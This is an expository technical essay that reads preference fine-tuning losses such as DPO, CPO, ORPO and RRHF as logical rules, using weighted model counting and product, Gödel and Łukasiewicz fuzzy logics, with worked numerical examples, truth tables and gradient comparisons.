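# The differentiable logic implicit in preference objectives, and what it predicts about preference fine-tuning

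## Preference pairs, logical rules and ways of making logic differentiable

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to write text from a very large corpus. Developers collect prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which is better, and train the model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO is a loss function, meaning a number computed from the model's probabilities that training is meant to reduce.

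A loss of this kind comes from statistics, but it can also be read as the logical rule that if the model treats the worse response as a valid answer, it should treat the better one as valid too. Logical rules are either true or false, whereas gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to lower the loss, needs quantities that vary smoothly. Researchers who combine neural networks with symbolic logic have devised several ways to turn a rule into a smooth function. It is an open question which of these a given preference loss corresponds to, and whether knowing this helps predict how fine-tuning changes a model.

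### From a preference pair to a loss

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, take an example from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. The prompt asks whether drinking brake fluid will kill you. The dispreferred response is "No, drinking brake fluid will not kill you." The preferred response also denies that it will kill you, but warns of extreme danger and lists vomiting, dizziness, fainting and kidney damage. Brake fluid can be lethal, so neither response is good. The preference pair records only that one is better than the other.

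The prompt is x, the preferred response (the "winner") is y_w, and the dispreferred response (the "loser") is y_l. The model gives y_w probability w and y_l probability l.

To learn from such labels, a method needs some account of how they arise. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

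P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Under this assumption, if the log-odds of preferring A to B are 1, and those of preferring B to C are also 1, the log-odds of preferring A to C must be exactly 2. Real preferences may not add up like this even when they rank A, B and C consistently, and Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that using a larger model does nothing to remove the resulting error.

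Before DPO, the usual procedure had two steps. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the labels, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high reward. A penalty kept the model near its starting point, a frozen copy called the reference model, π_ref. The strength of the penalty is a number called β. Rafailov and colleagues began from the known solution of that second step. The best model π multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalizing constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

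r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

Nobody can compute the last term in practice, because it involves a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and the separate reward model goes with it. What remains is a quantity called the margin,

m = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

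and the DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βm), which training averages over the dataset.

The reference model is normally the model before preference fine-tuning, so the margin starts at zero. β determines how large a margin the model needs to assign a given probability to the observed preference. For a probability of 0.88, the margin must be 20 when β is 0.1 but only 4 when β is 0.5, which is why a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

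The gradient of the loss shows what a training step tries to do:

∇L = −β σ(−βm) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

Gradient descent moves against this, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred response, with equal coefficients. The factor σ(−βm) weights the pair. It starts at one half, approaches 1 when the model has the pair badly in the wrong order, and shrinks as the margin grows. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 20, it is about 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model's output could degenerate.

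A positive margin means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's is higher than it was under the reference model. As Wills and colleagues point out, the preferred response may still be less probable than the dispreferred one.

Developers still commonly use pairwise fine-tuning to finish a model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates its spread to the release of Zephyr-β in October 2023 and lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that followed. Its place in training varies across recent reports. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Tülu 3* put DPO between supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. *Limite 1B* (2026) also has a short DPO run before reinforcement learning, while *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts DPO after it, as the fourth of five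 stages. *Olmo 3* uses its pairs to improve reasoning as well as to match people's preferences. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs for one version of Olmo 3 set an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model against one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The developers of *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, used more than 200,000 pairs.

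Mistral uses an online variant in *Ministral 3* (2026). The current model generates two responses to each prompt, a reward model evaluates them, and the loss weights each response by its estimated chance of being the better one. This is the last training stage for Mistral's reasoning models. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a very similar setup.

The probability of a whole response is usually tiny, which matters once logic is applied to it. A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities, which are many numbers below 1. If a response has 60 tokens and the average log-probability per token is −1, its probability is e^−60, or roughly 10^−26, which is ordinary for a good answer of a few sentences.

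Some losses therefore normalize for length by dividing the log-probability of the response by its number of tokens. This amounts to replacing the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean, which for the same response is e^−1, about 0.37. Meng, Xia and Chen included length normalization in *SimPO* (2024), a loss that uses no reference model, and also tested the loss with the normalization removed. The model then learned poorly from pairs whose preferred response was the shorter one, and it came to favour long outputs. The original DPO loss does not normalize. In the formulas of Richardson and colleagues, w and l can be either normalized or unnormalized, but their experiments always normalize.

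### A rule about two responses

Propositional logic uses connectives to combine statements that are either true or false into larger statements. The two basic statements for a preference pair are that y_w is a valid response to the prompt and that y_l is. Richardson and colleagues suggest thinking of a response as valid when the model's probability for it exceeds some threshold, although their results do not depend on which threshold is used. The letters w and l will stand for both these statements and their probabilities.

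The connectives needed are "and", "or", "not" and "if-then", the last written with an arrow. Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, and a truth table gives the truth value of each compound statement in each combination. The final column gives each row a weight, which is used below.

| l | w | not l | l and w | l or w | l → w | Weight of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true | lw |
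| true | false | false | false | true | false | l(1 − w) |
| false | true | true | false | true | true | (1 − l)w |
| false | false | true | false | false | true | (1 − l)(1 − w) |

The rule l → w means "if the dispreferred response is valid, so is the preferred one". It rules out only the case where the model accepts the worse answer and rejects the better one. In the brake-fluid example, a model may accept both answers, neither, or only the one with the warning, but not only the bare "No".

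In the last two rows, l is false, so the rule is true whatever the value of w. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, because the "if" condition is not met. The bottom row is the both-false state, where the model treats neither response as valid and the rule holds without the preferred response gaining anything. The rule can also be written as "not l, or w", which has the same truth values and is likewise true whenever l is false.

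A truth table has no gradient, so gradient descent cannot use it directly. Training requires a differentiable logic, which *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) defines as a logic together with a scheme for translating its formulas into differentiable loss functions. There are two main ways to make logic differentiable.

### Counting the rows that satisfy the rule

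The first route keeps every statement strictly true or false and puts the uncertainty into probabilities. Suppose y_l is valid with probability l and y_w with probability w, independently of each other. Each row of the truth table then has a probability, the one in its last column. The weighted model count (WMC) of a formula is the total probability of the rows in which the formula is true. (A "model" in this phrase is logicians' jargon for a satisfying assignment of true and false, and has nothing to do with language models.) For a formula P over any number of statements with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on,

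WMC(P) = Σ over assignments satisfying P of [ Π p_i over statements true in it × Π (1 − p_i) over statements false in it ]

For the preference rule, three rows qualify:

WMC(l → w) = lw + (1 − l)w + (1 − l)(1 − w) = lw + (1 − l) = 1 − l + lw

The last two terms of the sum add up to 1 − l because together they cover every case in which l is false. Subtracting the weight of the one failing row from 1 gives the same total, 1 − l(1 − w). With l at 0.4 and w at 0.3, the three rows that satisfy the rule have weights 0.12, 0.18 and 0.42, and the count is 0.72.

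*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) turns this probability into a loss by taking its negative logarithm. In the example, this semantic loss is −log 0.72, or about 0.33. It measures how surprising it would be for the formula to be satisfied if each statement were made true or false at random, with the given probabilities. When the formula is a single statement with probability p, the semantic loss is −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy loss of supervised learning.

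Xu and colleagues proved that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant multiple, that satisfies a set of axioms they wrote down. One axiom requires that a stricter formula never have a lower loss than a looser one, so two formulas with the same truth table always get the same loss, however they are written. Another axiom builds in the independent draws, an assumption that has to be stipulated for language models. A model that samples one response cannot produce y_w and y_l at once, so "valid" has to mean something other than "the response that came out", and using the model's probability as the weight on the statement that a response is valid is also a stipulation.

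Weighted model counting is older than semantic loss and has long been used for probabilistic reasoning. In general it is very hard to compute, because the number of rows doubles with every added statement. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) discuss this difficulty at length in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*. It does not arise here, because a rule about two responses has only four rows. Richardson and colleagues extend the method with constraints on which rows enter the count, which they call a preference structure. The calculation above uses every row.

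### Degrees of truth

The second route is fuzzy logic, which changes the logic itself by letting a statement be true to a degree, from 0 to 1. The connectives become functions of those degrees. Logicians developed the idea for vague statements such as "this person is tall", where 0.4 means that the statement is partly true, not that it has a 40 percent chance of being true. For a preference pair, w and l are the degrees to which the two responses are valid. Maene and colleagues say fuzzy logics are arguably the most common way to give logic a meaning inside neural networks.

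The basic ingredient is a t-norm (short for triangular norm), a function that represents "and". A function is a t-norm if its output does not depend on the order or grouping of the inputs, raising an input never lowers the output, and combining a statement with a fully true one leaves the statement's degree of truth unchanged. The three most important here are the product, which multiplies the two degrees; the Gödel t-norm, which takes the smaller; and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, which adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. In all three systems, "not a" is 1 − a, and "or" follows from "and" and "not", since "a or c" means that a and c are not both false.

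"If a then c" leaves more room for choice. An S-implication copies the classical equivalence and computes "not a, or c" with the fuzzy "or". An R-implication asks instead for the largest degree b such that "a and b" does not exceed c. Under the product t-norm that means the largest b with ab ≤ c, which is c/a, or 1 if a is already no greater than c. In classical logic the two constructions give the same truth table. In fuzzy logic they usually part company, as the formulas van Krieken and colleagues collect make plain:

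| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | ac | min(a, c) | max(a + c − 1, 0) |
| a or c | a + c − ac | max(a, c) | min(a + c, 1) |
| If a then c (S-implication) | 1 − a + ac | max(1 − a, c) | min(1 − a + c, 1) |
| If a then c (R-implication) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | min(1 − a + c, 1) |

When a and c are both exactly 0 or 1, every entry agrees with the classical truth table. At intermediate values the entries differ. For the earlier values l = 0.4 and w = 0.3, with a = l and c = w, the S-implications give the preference rule a degree of 0.72 (product), 0.6 (Gödel) and 0.9 (Łukasiewicz), and the R-implications give 0.75, 0.3 and 0.9. The slopes with respect to l and w, which training follows, also differ. Richardson and colleagues again take the negative logarithm of the degree to turn it into a loss.

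The product S-implication, 1 − l + lw, is the same expression that weighted model counting produced. The two agree because l and w each occur only once in "not l, or w", and they can disagree for formulas that repeat a statement. For example, "l and l" is logically equivalent to l, so its weighted model count is l, or 0.4 in the example above. The product t-norm gives 0.16 and the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives 0, while the Gödel t-norm, which takes the smaller of its two inputs, gives 0.4. A fuzzy loss can therefore depend on which of several equivalent formulas is used to write a rule.

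## Translating preference losses into logical formulas by weighted model counting

Weighted model counting starts from a formula and produces a loss. DPO and its variants, however, came from statistical derivations or from changes to earlier losses to fix some problem, not from logical formulas. Richardson and colleagues (ICML 2025) therefore work backwards from an existing loss to find a formula that would produce exactly that loss. They call this decompilation, after the software term for recovering readable source code from a finished program.

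### Writing a loss as a single ratio

The method needs every loss in the same shape. The DPO loss is −log σ(βm), and the margin m is a difference of logarithms, so it collapses into the logarithm of one fraction:

m = log [ w r_l / (l r_w) ]

Here r_w and r_l are the probabilities that the reference model gives to the preferred and dispreferred responses. Several other losses also have the form −log σ(β log(top/bottom)) and differ from DPO only in the fraction.

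| Loss | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (CE) | w | 1 − w |
| Cross-entropy with unlikelihood (CEUnl) | w(1 − l) | 1 − w(1 − l) |
| CPO | w | l |
| ORPO | w(1 − l) | l(1 − w) |
| DPO | w r_l | l r_w |

The first two losses are baselines. Cross-entropy is ordinary training on the preferred response, and adding the unlikelihood term also penalizes the dispreferred one. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) is DPO without the reference model. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) compares the odds of the two responses, where a response with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p).

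The published CPO and ORPO losses also include a cross-entropy term that raises the probability of the preferred response. Richardson and colleagues leave that term out of their analysis, so "ORPO" below means only the odds-ratio part of the loss.

Semantic loss already has the required shape. A formula and its negation divide the rows of the truth table between them, so their counts add up to 1, and a little algebra gives

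WMC(P) = σ( log [ WMC(P) / WMC(not P) ] )

For the rule l → w with l = 0.4 and w = 0.3, the weighted model counts of the rule and its negation are 0.72 and 0.28. The logarithm of their ratio is about 0.94, and σ(0.94) is 0.72 again. The semantic loss of a formula P is therefore −log σ of the log ratio of P's count to the count of "not P". Decompiling a preference loss means finding a formula whose count matches the numerator of the loss's ratio and whose negation's count matches the denominator. Richardson and colleagues add a multiplier β to semantic loss so that its form matches that of the preference losses, and setting β to 1 recovers the original semantic loss.

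### From arithmetic to logic

The translation turns each probability into a statement, so w becomes "y_w is valid". It turns subtraction from 1 into "not", multiplication into "and", and addition into "or". The numerator of the ORPO fraction, w(1 − l), becomes "w and not l", and the denominator, l(1 − w), becomes "l and not w".

The translation is exact only if the count of each formula equals the expression it came from. This can fail for sums. With l = 0.4 and w = 0.3, the sum w + l is 0.7, but "w or l" has a count of only 0.58, because the sum counts the row where both statements are true twice and the formula counts it once. Richardson and colleagues therefore require the terms of a sum to be disjoint, which means that for any two terms, some statement appears plain in one and negated in the other. The sum lw + (1 − l) qualifies because l is plain in the first term and negated in the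 second.

Powers cause a similar problem, because "w and w" has the same count as w alone. They appear in DPOP, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Even after Richardson and colleagues simplify the penalty, the DPOP fraction contains squares. They handle these by adding a copy of the squared statement, with the same probability, and treating the two copies as separate statements. This gives the right numbers but is logically awkward, because the formula now has two independent statements about the validity of one response, and in some rows one is true and the other false.

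### Why one formula cannot express CPO

No single formula works even for CPO, the simplest preference loss in the table. The numerator of its ratio is w and the denominator is l, but l is not the negation of w, so the formula can't simply be w. No other formula has the right ratio of counts either. Richardson and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1 by checking all sixteen possible truth tables for two statements.

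A numerical example shows why. Let w and l both be 0.1. The CPO ratio is then 1, so P and "not P" would each need a count of 0.5. The four rows of the truth table weigh 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. A formula's count is at least 0.81 if it is true in the both-false row and at most 0.19 otherwise, so no formula has a count of 0.5. The same example rules out a single formula for ORPO, whose ratio is also 1 when w and l are equal. DPO involves four probabilities. If all of them are 0.1, the row in which every statement is false weighs about 0.66, so no single formula works for DPO either.

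The baseline losses can be translated without this difficulty. Cross-entropy is the semantic loss of the statement w, and adding the unlikelihood term gives the semantic loss of "w and not l".

Proposition 1 assumes that a translation must satisfy what Richardson and colleagues call compositionality. Each distinct probability in the loss becomes one statement, weighted by that probability, and the formulas combine only those statements. Without this assumption, almost any loss has a formula. For example, we could add the statement "a judge would prefer y_w" and give it the probability w/(w + l). The semantic loss of that one statement would be the CPO loss with β = 1. This encoding is correct but useless, because everything of interest is in the weight. The proposition therefore rules out compositional translations, which are the only ones from which we could learn much about the loss.

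The failure also makes sense philosophically. Richardson and colleagues point to work from the 1960s by Richard Jeffrey and Nicholas Rescher, in which preferring one thing to another means that one proposition scores higher than a second, which may be logically unrelated to it. On that view, a preference involves two formulas, and there is no reason to expect one to be the negation of the other.

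### Preference structures

Richardson and colleagues keep two formulas, one for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom, and repackage them as a single rule with two constraints. The result is a preference structure, which has three parts:

- a core formula, P
- a conditioning constraint, P_C, which a row must satisfy to enter either count
- an additive constraint, P_A, which picks out rows that enter both counts

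The two formulas to count are then

top: (P or P_A) and P_C

bottom: (not P or P_A) and P_C

Any two formulas fit this pattern. If T is the formula for the top and B the formula for the bottom, the construction is

P = B → T, P_C = T or B, P_A = T and B

If T is true and B is false in a row, the implication holds and the row enters only the top count. If B is true and T is false, the implication fails and the row enters only the bottom count. A row that satisfies both formulas satisfies P_A and enters both counts. A row that satisfies neither formula violates P_C and enters neither count.

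The full algorithm translates the top and bottom of the fraction, builds the three formulas and, optionally, simplifies them. Simplifying does not affect the counts, because they depend only on the formulas' truth tables. Richardson and colleagues prove that for any loss whose top and bottom meet the disjointness condition, the ratio of the two counts equals the original fraction. They also give a few lines of Python that translate ORPO using a standard algebra library.

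The proof guarantees that the translation is faithful, but not that the resulting rule explains anything about training. The algorithm would return an "if-then" rule for any two formulas, so that form alone tells us nothing about preference learning. The informative parts are what the implication simplifies to and which rows the constraints affect.

The conditioning constraint removes the rows where B and T are both false. These are all the rows in which the rule before simplification, B → T, holds vacuously without T being true.

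For the baselines, the bottom formula is the negation of the top one, so each row enters exactly one count. In every row, the conditioning constraint is then "true" and the additive constraint is "false". In the preprint, Richardson and colleagues list "false" as the conditioning constraint for both baselines. This must be a slip, because that constraint would remove every row and leave zero divided by zero, and their own truth tables for the baselines include all four rows.

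### CPO and ORPO row by row

For CPO, T is w and B is l. The core formula is l → w, the conditioning constraint is "l or w", and the additive constraint is "l and w". For ORPO, T is "w and not l" and B is "l and not w", so the core formula is "if l and not w, then w and not l". Because no row satisfies both T and B, ORPO has no additive rows, and its core formula holds exactly when B is false, which is equivalent to l → w. Its conditioning constraint is that exactly one of l and w is true.

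CPO and ORPO therefore share a rule but differ in their constraints, since CPO requires at least one valid response and ORPO requires exactly one. The table below compares them with the same rule without constraints, a loss Richardson and colleagues call unCPO. "For" means that a row is included in the top count, and "against" means that it is included in the bottom count. The weights use l = 0.4 and w = 0.3.

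| l | w | Weight | Rule alone (unCPO) | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.12 | for | both | left out |
| true | false | 0.28 | against | against | against |
| false | true | 0.18 | for | for | for |
| false | false | 0.42 | for | left out | left out |
| | | Top / bottom | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.18 / 0.28 |

In the first row, the model accepts both responses. The rule holds here, so unCPO counts the row in the rule's favour. CPO adds the row's weight to both the numerator and the denominator, which moves the ratio towards 1, and ORPO leaves it out. This is the only row that CPO and ORPO treat differently, so adding its weight of 0.12 to both parts of the ORPO fraction, 0.18/0.28, gives the CPO fraction, 0.30/0.40.

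The second row, where the model accepts only the worse response, breaks the rule and counts against all three losses. The third row, where the model accepts only the better one, counts in favour of all three.

The both-false row separates the published losses from unCPO. It has the largest weight in the example, and it supplies more than half of the unCPO top count. CPO and ORPO leave it out. A model that accepts neither answer about brake fluid has obeyed the rule, but it has expressed no preference between the answers, so leaving the row out is a reasonable thing for a preference loss to do. The core loss for unCPO is

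log [ (lw + 1 − l) / (l(1 − w)) ]

and with β at 1 it yields the semantic loss of the plain rule, about 0.33 in this example. Richardson and colleagues call the expression cumbersome and remark that it would be very hard to reach by modifying DPO.

With β at 1, the ORPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred response is the valid one, given that exactly one response is valid. That probability is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. The corresponding ratio for CPO, 0.30/0.70, is still a Bradley-Terry probability, but it isn't the probability of any event in this truth table. The three rows involved weigh only 0.58 in total, and the 0.70 comes from counting the first row twice.

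The difference between the two constraints matters more or less depending on length normalization. In the example from the previous section, a 60-token response had an unnormalized probability of around 10^−26. If both responses have probabilities that small, the row where both are valid weighs about 10^−52, and moving it in or out of the counts has too small an effect to change the computed loss. CPO and ORPO are then the same loss in practice. With normalized probabilities of around 0.37, the row weighs about 0.14, which is large enough for the difference to matter. According to Richardson and colleagues, ORPO as originally published normalizes for length while CPO does not.

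The results do not depend on the logistic function in −log σ. Other functions turn the same structures into the IPO and SLiC losses. The rule l → w also gives the RRHF loss if fuzzy logic replaces weighted model counting.

### DPO and the reference model

DPO has four statements, because the reference model also accepts or rejects each response. The top of its fraction becomes "the trained model accepts y_w and the reference model accepts y_l". The bottom is the reverse, "the trained model accepts y_l and the reference model accepts y_w". The core formula is that the bottom statement implies the top one, and Richardson and colleagues show that this is equivalent to two simpler rules:

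1. If the reference model accepts the preferred response and the trained model accepts the dispreferred one, the trained model must accept the preferred one too.
2. If the reference model accepts the preferred response and rejects the dispreferred one, the trained model must reject the dispreferred one.

The first rule requires l → w to hold when the reference model accepts the better answer. The second requires the trained model to keep rejecting any answer that a well-behaved reference model rejects.

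Four statements give a truth table with sixteen rows. The rows are easiest to follow in a grid, with the truth values for the reference model down the side and those for the trained model across the top.

| Reference model accepts | Trained model accepts both | Only y_w | Only y_l | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | both | for | against | left out |
| Only y_w | against | left out | against | left out |
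| Only y_l | for | for | left out | left out |
| Neither | left out | left out | left out | left out |

When the reference model accepts both responses, DPO treats the trained model as CPO does. When the reference model accepts only the preferred response, accepting the dispreferred one counts against the trained model, and nothing can count in its favor. When the reference model accepts only the dispreferred response, accepting the preferred one counts in the trained model's favor, whether or not it also accepts the dispreferred one. When the reference model accepts neither, nothing the trained model accepts counts for or against it.

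Thirteen of the sixteen rows satisfy the core formula, but only four enter the top count, and one of those also enters the bottom count. The nine left out include the row in which both models accept the better answer and reject the worse one, which looks like the ideal outcome. In the brake-fluid example, if the reference model already accepts the answer with the warning and rejects the bare "No", and the trained model does the same, this adds nothing to DPO's top count.

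Richardson and colleagues consider the core formula sensible, but write that the conditioning constraints are "hard to justify from first principles". They add that the constraints make DPO neither stricter nor looser than either of the two baselines. This is partly because both baselines count the missing row in favour.

The row also has an explanation outside logic. The DPO margin measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and a trained model that agrees with the reference model has not moved. The reference terms come from the reward that Rafailov and colleagues derived, where they have a definite purpose. The odd constraints may therefore show that true-or-false values are a poor way to describe a loss about change, more than they show a flaw in DPO. Richardson and colleagues lean toward the opposite view and treat the odd constraints as a reason to try variants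 of DPO with different ones.

The framework makes it easy to add a reference model to a loss by multiplying the numerator of its fraction by r_l and the denominator by r_w. This turns CPO into DPO, and ORPO into a new loss whose core formula is only the first of DPO's two rules. It also gives a new version of cross-entropy, with the rule that if the reference model accepts the preferred response, the trained model should too.

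SimPO has the same structure as DPO, even though it uses no reference model. It subtracts a fixed number γ from log(w/l), and Richardson and colleagues reinterpret γ as the output of an imaginary reference model that favours y_w over y_l by a factor of e^γ. When γ is not zero, this reinterpretation fails if the data contain the pairs A over B, B over C and A over C, because the imaginary model would have to favour A over C by a factor of both e^γ and e^2γ. Richardson and colleagues therefore assume that the data contain no such triples and no cycles.

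### How many losses there are

When a loss is written as a truth table, each row can count for, against, both ways or not at all. A table for n statements has 2^n rows with four options each, so there are 4^(2^n) possible losses. For the two statements in CPO and ORPO, that is 4^4, or 256. For the four statements in DPO, it is 4^16, or 4,294,967,296, which is the "4.3 billion" variations on DPO that Richardson and colleagues mention.

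The figure is only an upper bound on the number of useful losses. Some ways of filling in the table are trivial because one side is empty or the two sides are identical. These account for 46 of the 256, but fewer than 200,000 of the 4.3 billion.

Duplicates and reversals reduce the number further. With four statements available, the top could be "w and r_w" and the bottom "l and r_w". The shared factor cancels and leaves w/l, which is CPO again. Every table also has a reversed version with top and bottom exchanged. If the original raises the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, the reversed version does the opposite, so at most half of the total can have the intended effect. Many of the rest mark rows in patterns that correspond to no recognizable preference.

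### Stricter and looser losses

To navigate this space, Richardson and colleagues adapt the logical notion of entailment. One formula entails another if the second is true in every row where the first is true. In their version, preference structure 1 entails structure 2 if every row that counts for structure 1 also counts for structure 2, and every row that counts against structure 2 also counts against structure 1. Structure 1 is then at least as demanding as structure 2 in both respects.

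They prove that the more demanding structure never has the lower loss, whatever the model and data. Its top count is no larger than the other structure's because it adds up a subset of the same non-negative weights, and its bottom count is no smaller because it adds up a superset. Its ratio is therefore no larger, and −log σ falls as the ratio rises. This last step fails for the squared loss in IPO, which starts to rise again once the log ratio passes a target. Two structures that entail each other have identical losses.

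CPO and ORPO both entail unCPO, so both losses are higher than the unCPO loss whenever w and l lie strictly between 0 and 1. Neither CPO nor ORPO entails the other, and which loss is higher depends on w and l. With w = 0.3, l = 0.4 and β = 1, the ORPO loss is 0.94 and the CPO loss is 0.85. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the preferred response is more probable, the ORPO loss is lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.56 for CPO.

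Entailment orders the losses in a lattice from strictest to loosest. For losses without a reference model, Richardson and colleagues enumerate the sixteen structures from cross-entropy with unlikelihood, at the strict end, to unCPO, at the loose end. There are sixteen because every loss in this range must count the "only y_w" row of the truth table in favour and the "only y_l" row against, which leaves four options for the both-true row and four for the both-false row. The grid below lists all sixteen under the paper's names, some of which are just labels, and gives the value of each loss at l = 0.4, w = 0.3 and β = 1.

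| Both-false row | Both-true row: against | Left out | Both | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | CEUnl 1.71 | l3 1.59 | sCE 1.32 | CE 1.20 |
| Left out | cUNL 1.17 | ORPO 0.94 | CPO 0.85 | cCPO 0.66 |
| Both | l20 0.86 | qfUNL 0.77 | l5 0.76 | bCE 0.68 |
| For | fUNL 0.51 | cfUNL 0.38 | l14 0.44 | unCPO 0.33 |

Changing either row from "against" to "left out" or "both", or from either of those to "for", makes the loss looser. "Left out" and "both" are not comparable with each other, so CPO and ORPO are not comparable either. The numbers in the grid also show this, since cfUNL has a lower loss than l14 in the bottom line but a higher loss in the three lines above.

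These comparisons hold the model fixed and compare loss values. Gradient descent depends on the slope of the loss, so a stricter loss need not train a better model, and the lattice does not rank losses by the quality of the models they train.

Only four of the sixteen losses are established: the two baselines, plus CPO and ORPO. Nine, including CPO, ORPO and unCPO, have the core formula l → w, which means that if the worse response is valid, so is the better one. This rule leaves much about a loss undecided, and most of the differences lie in how the losses treat the rows where the model accepts both responses or neither. Three losses (cUNL, l20 and fUNL) have the core formula "not l", which requires only that the model reject the dispreferred response. Richardson and colleagues describe this region as unexplored. They conjecture that the sixteen include the most promising reference-free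 alternatives to CPO and ORPO, and they trained a small language model with four of the new losses: cCPO, qfUNL, cfUNL and unCPO.

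## The same preference rule under product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic

Nine of those sixteen losses share the rule l → w and differ only in which rows of the truth table they count. Changing the logic also produces different losses from the same rule. Fuzzy logic has no rows to include or exclude, so Richardson and colleagues drop both constraints when they use it. They compute the core formula's degree of truth T from w and l, and use −log T as the loss.

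### Five fuzzy losses from one rule

Under the product R-implication, T is w/l, capped at 1. The loss is therefore

−log min(1, w/l) = max(0, log l − log w)

This is zero when the preferred response is at least as probable as the dispreferred one, and otherwise the gap between their log-probabilities. Richardson and colleagues point out that this is the RRHF loss, which *RRHF* (2023) introduced for training on ranked lists of responses. RRHF uses length-normalized probabilities and sums the loss over every pair in the list. The sum also follows from product logic, which computes "and" by multiplying truth degrees. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the total is −log of the degree to which the rule holds for all the pairs at once. The published loss also includes a cross-entropy term, which the derivation leaves out.

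CPO is in effect RRHF with the corner at l = w smoothed. The CPO loss can be written as log(1 + (l/w)^β). Divided by β, it approaches the RRHF loss, max(0, log l − log w), as β grows.

The product S-implication gives T = 1 − l + lw, the weighted model count of the rule, so its loss is the semantic loss that appeared in the lattice as unCPO (with β = 1). *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) explains that product logic treats all proofs of a formula as independent, so it differs systematically from probability when they are not. The two proofs of l → w, "not l" and "w", have no statement in common, so product logic and probability agree here.

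In Łukasiewicz logic, the S- and R-implications coincide, and T is 1 − l + w, capped at 1. The loss depends on the difference between the two probabilities, whereas RRHF's depends on their ratio.

The Gödel R-implication gives T = w when l is greater than w, and 1 otherwise. While l is greater, the loss is −log w, the ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred response, and it drops abruptly to zero when w reaches l. With l at 0.4, for example, the loss falls from about 0.92 to zero. In *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021) note that this implication is not sub-differentiable, meaning that it lacks the slopes that gradient methods need even at corners, and they leave it out of their comparison.

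The Gödel S-implication is the larger of 1 − l and w, so its loss is the smaller of −log(1 − l) and −log w.

| Logic | Loss when l > w | Loss when l ≤ w |
|---|---|---|
| Product R (RRHF) | log l − log w | 0 |
| Product S (semantic loss) | −log(1 − l + lw) | same formula |
| Łukasiewicz | −log(1 − l + w) | 0 |
| Gödel R | −log w | 0 |
| Gödel S | −log max(1 − l, w) | same formula |

### Which response each loss moves

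In the gradient of each loss, the derivatives with respect to log w and log l are the coefficients that multiply ∇ log π(y_w|x) and ∇ log π(y_l|x), as in the DPO gradient earlier. A negative number under log w means that the loss pushes the probability of the preferred response up, and a positive number under log l means that it pushes the probability of the dispreferred response down.

The next table shows values calculated directly from the formulas for a pair in the wrong order, with w = 0.2 and l = 0.4. The top row shows weighted model counting with CPO's constraints and β = 1 for comparison.

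| Logic | Loss | Derivative by log w | Derivative by log l |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMC with CPO's constraints | 1.10 | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| Product S | 0.39 | −0.12 | +0.47 |
| Product R | 0.69 | −1 | +1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.22 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Gödel R | 1.61 | −1 | 0 |
| Gödel S | 0.51 | 0 | +0.67 |

All six losses come from the same rule, but they differ in how hard they push each response. CPO and RRHF push the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down equally hard. The Łukasiewicz loss pushes the dispreferred response down twice as hard as it pushes the preferred one up, and the product S-implication loss pushes it down four times as hard. The Gödel R-implication loss only raises the preferred response, and the Gödel S-implication loss only lowers the dispreferred one. These pushes apply to each response separately, but both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so they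 can still move in the same direction.

For the product S-implication, the derivatives are −lw/T and l(1 − w)/T. The downward push on y_l is therefore (1 − w)/w times the upward push on y_w. This ratio depends only on w, and the downward push is stronger whenever w is below one half.

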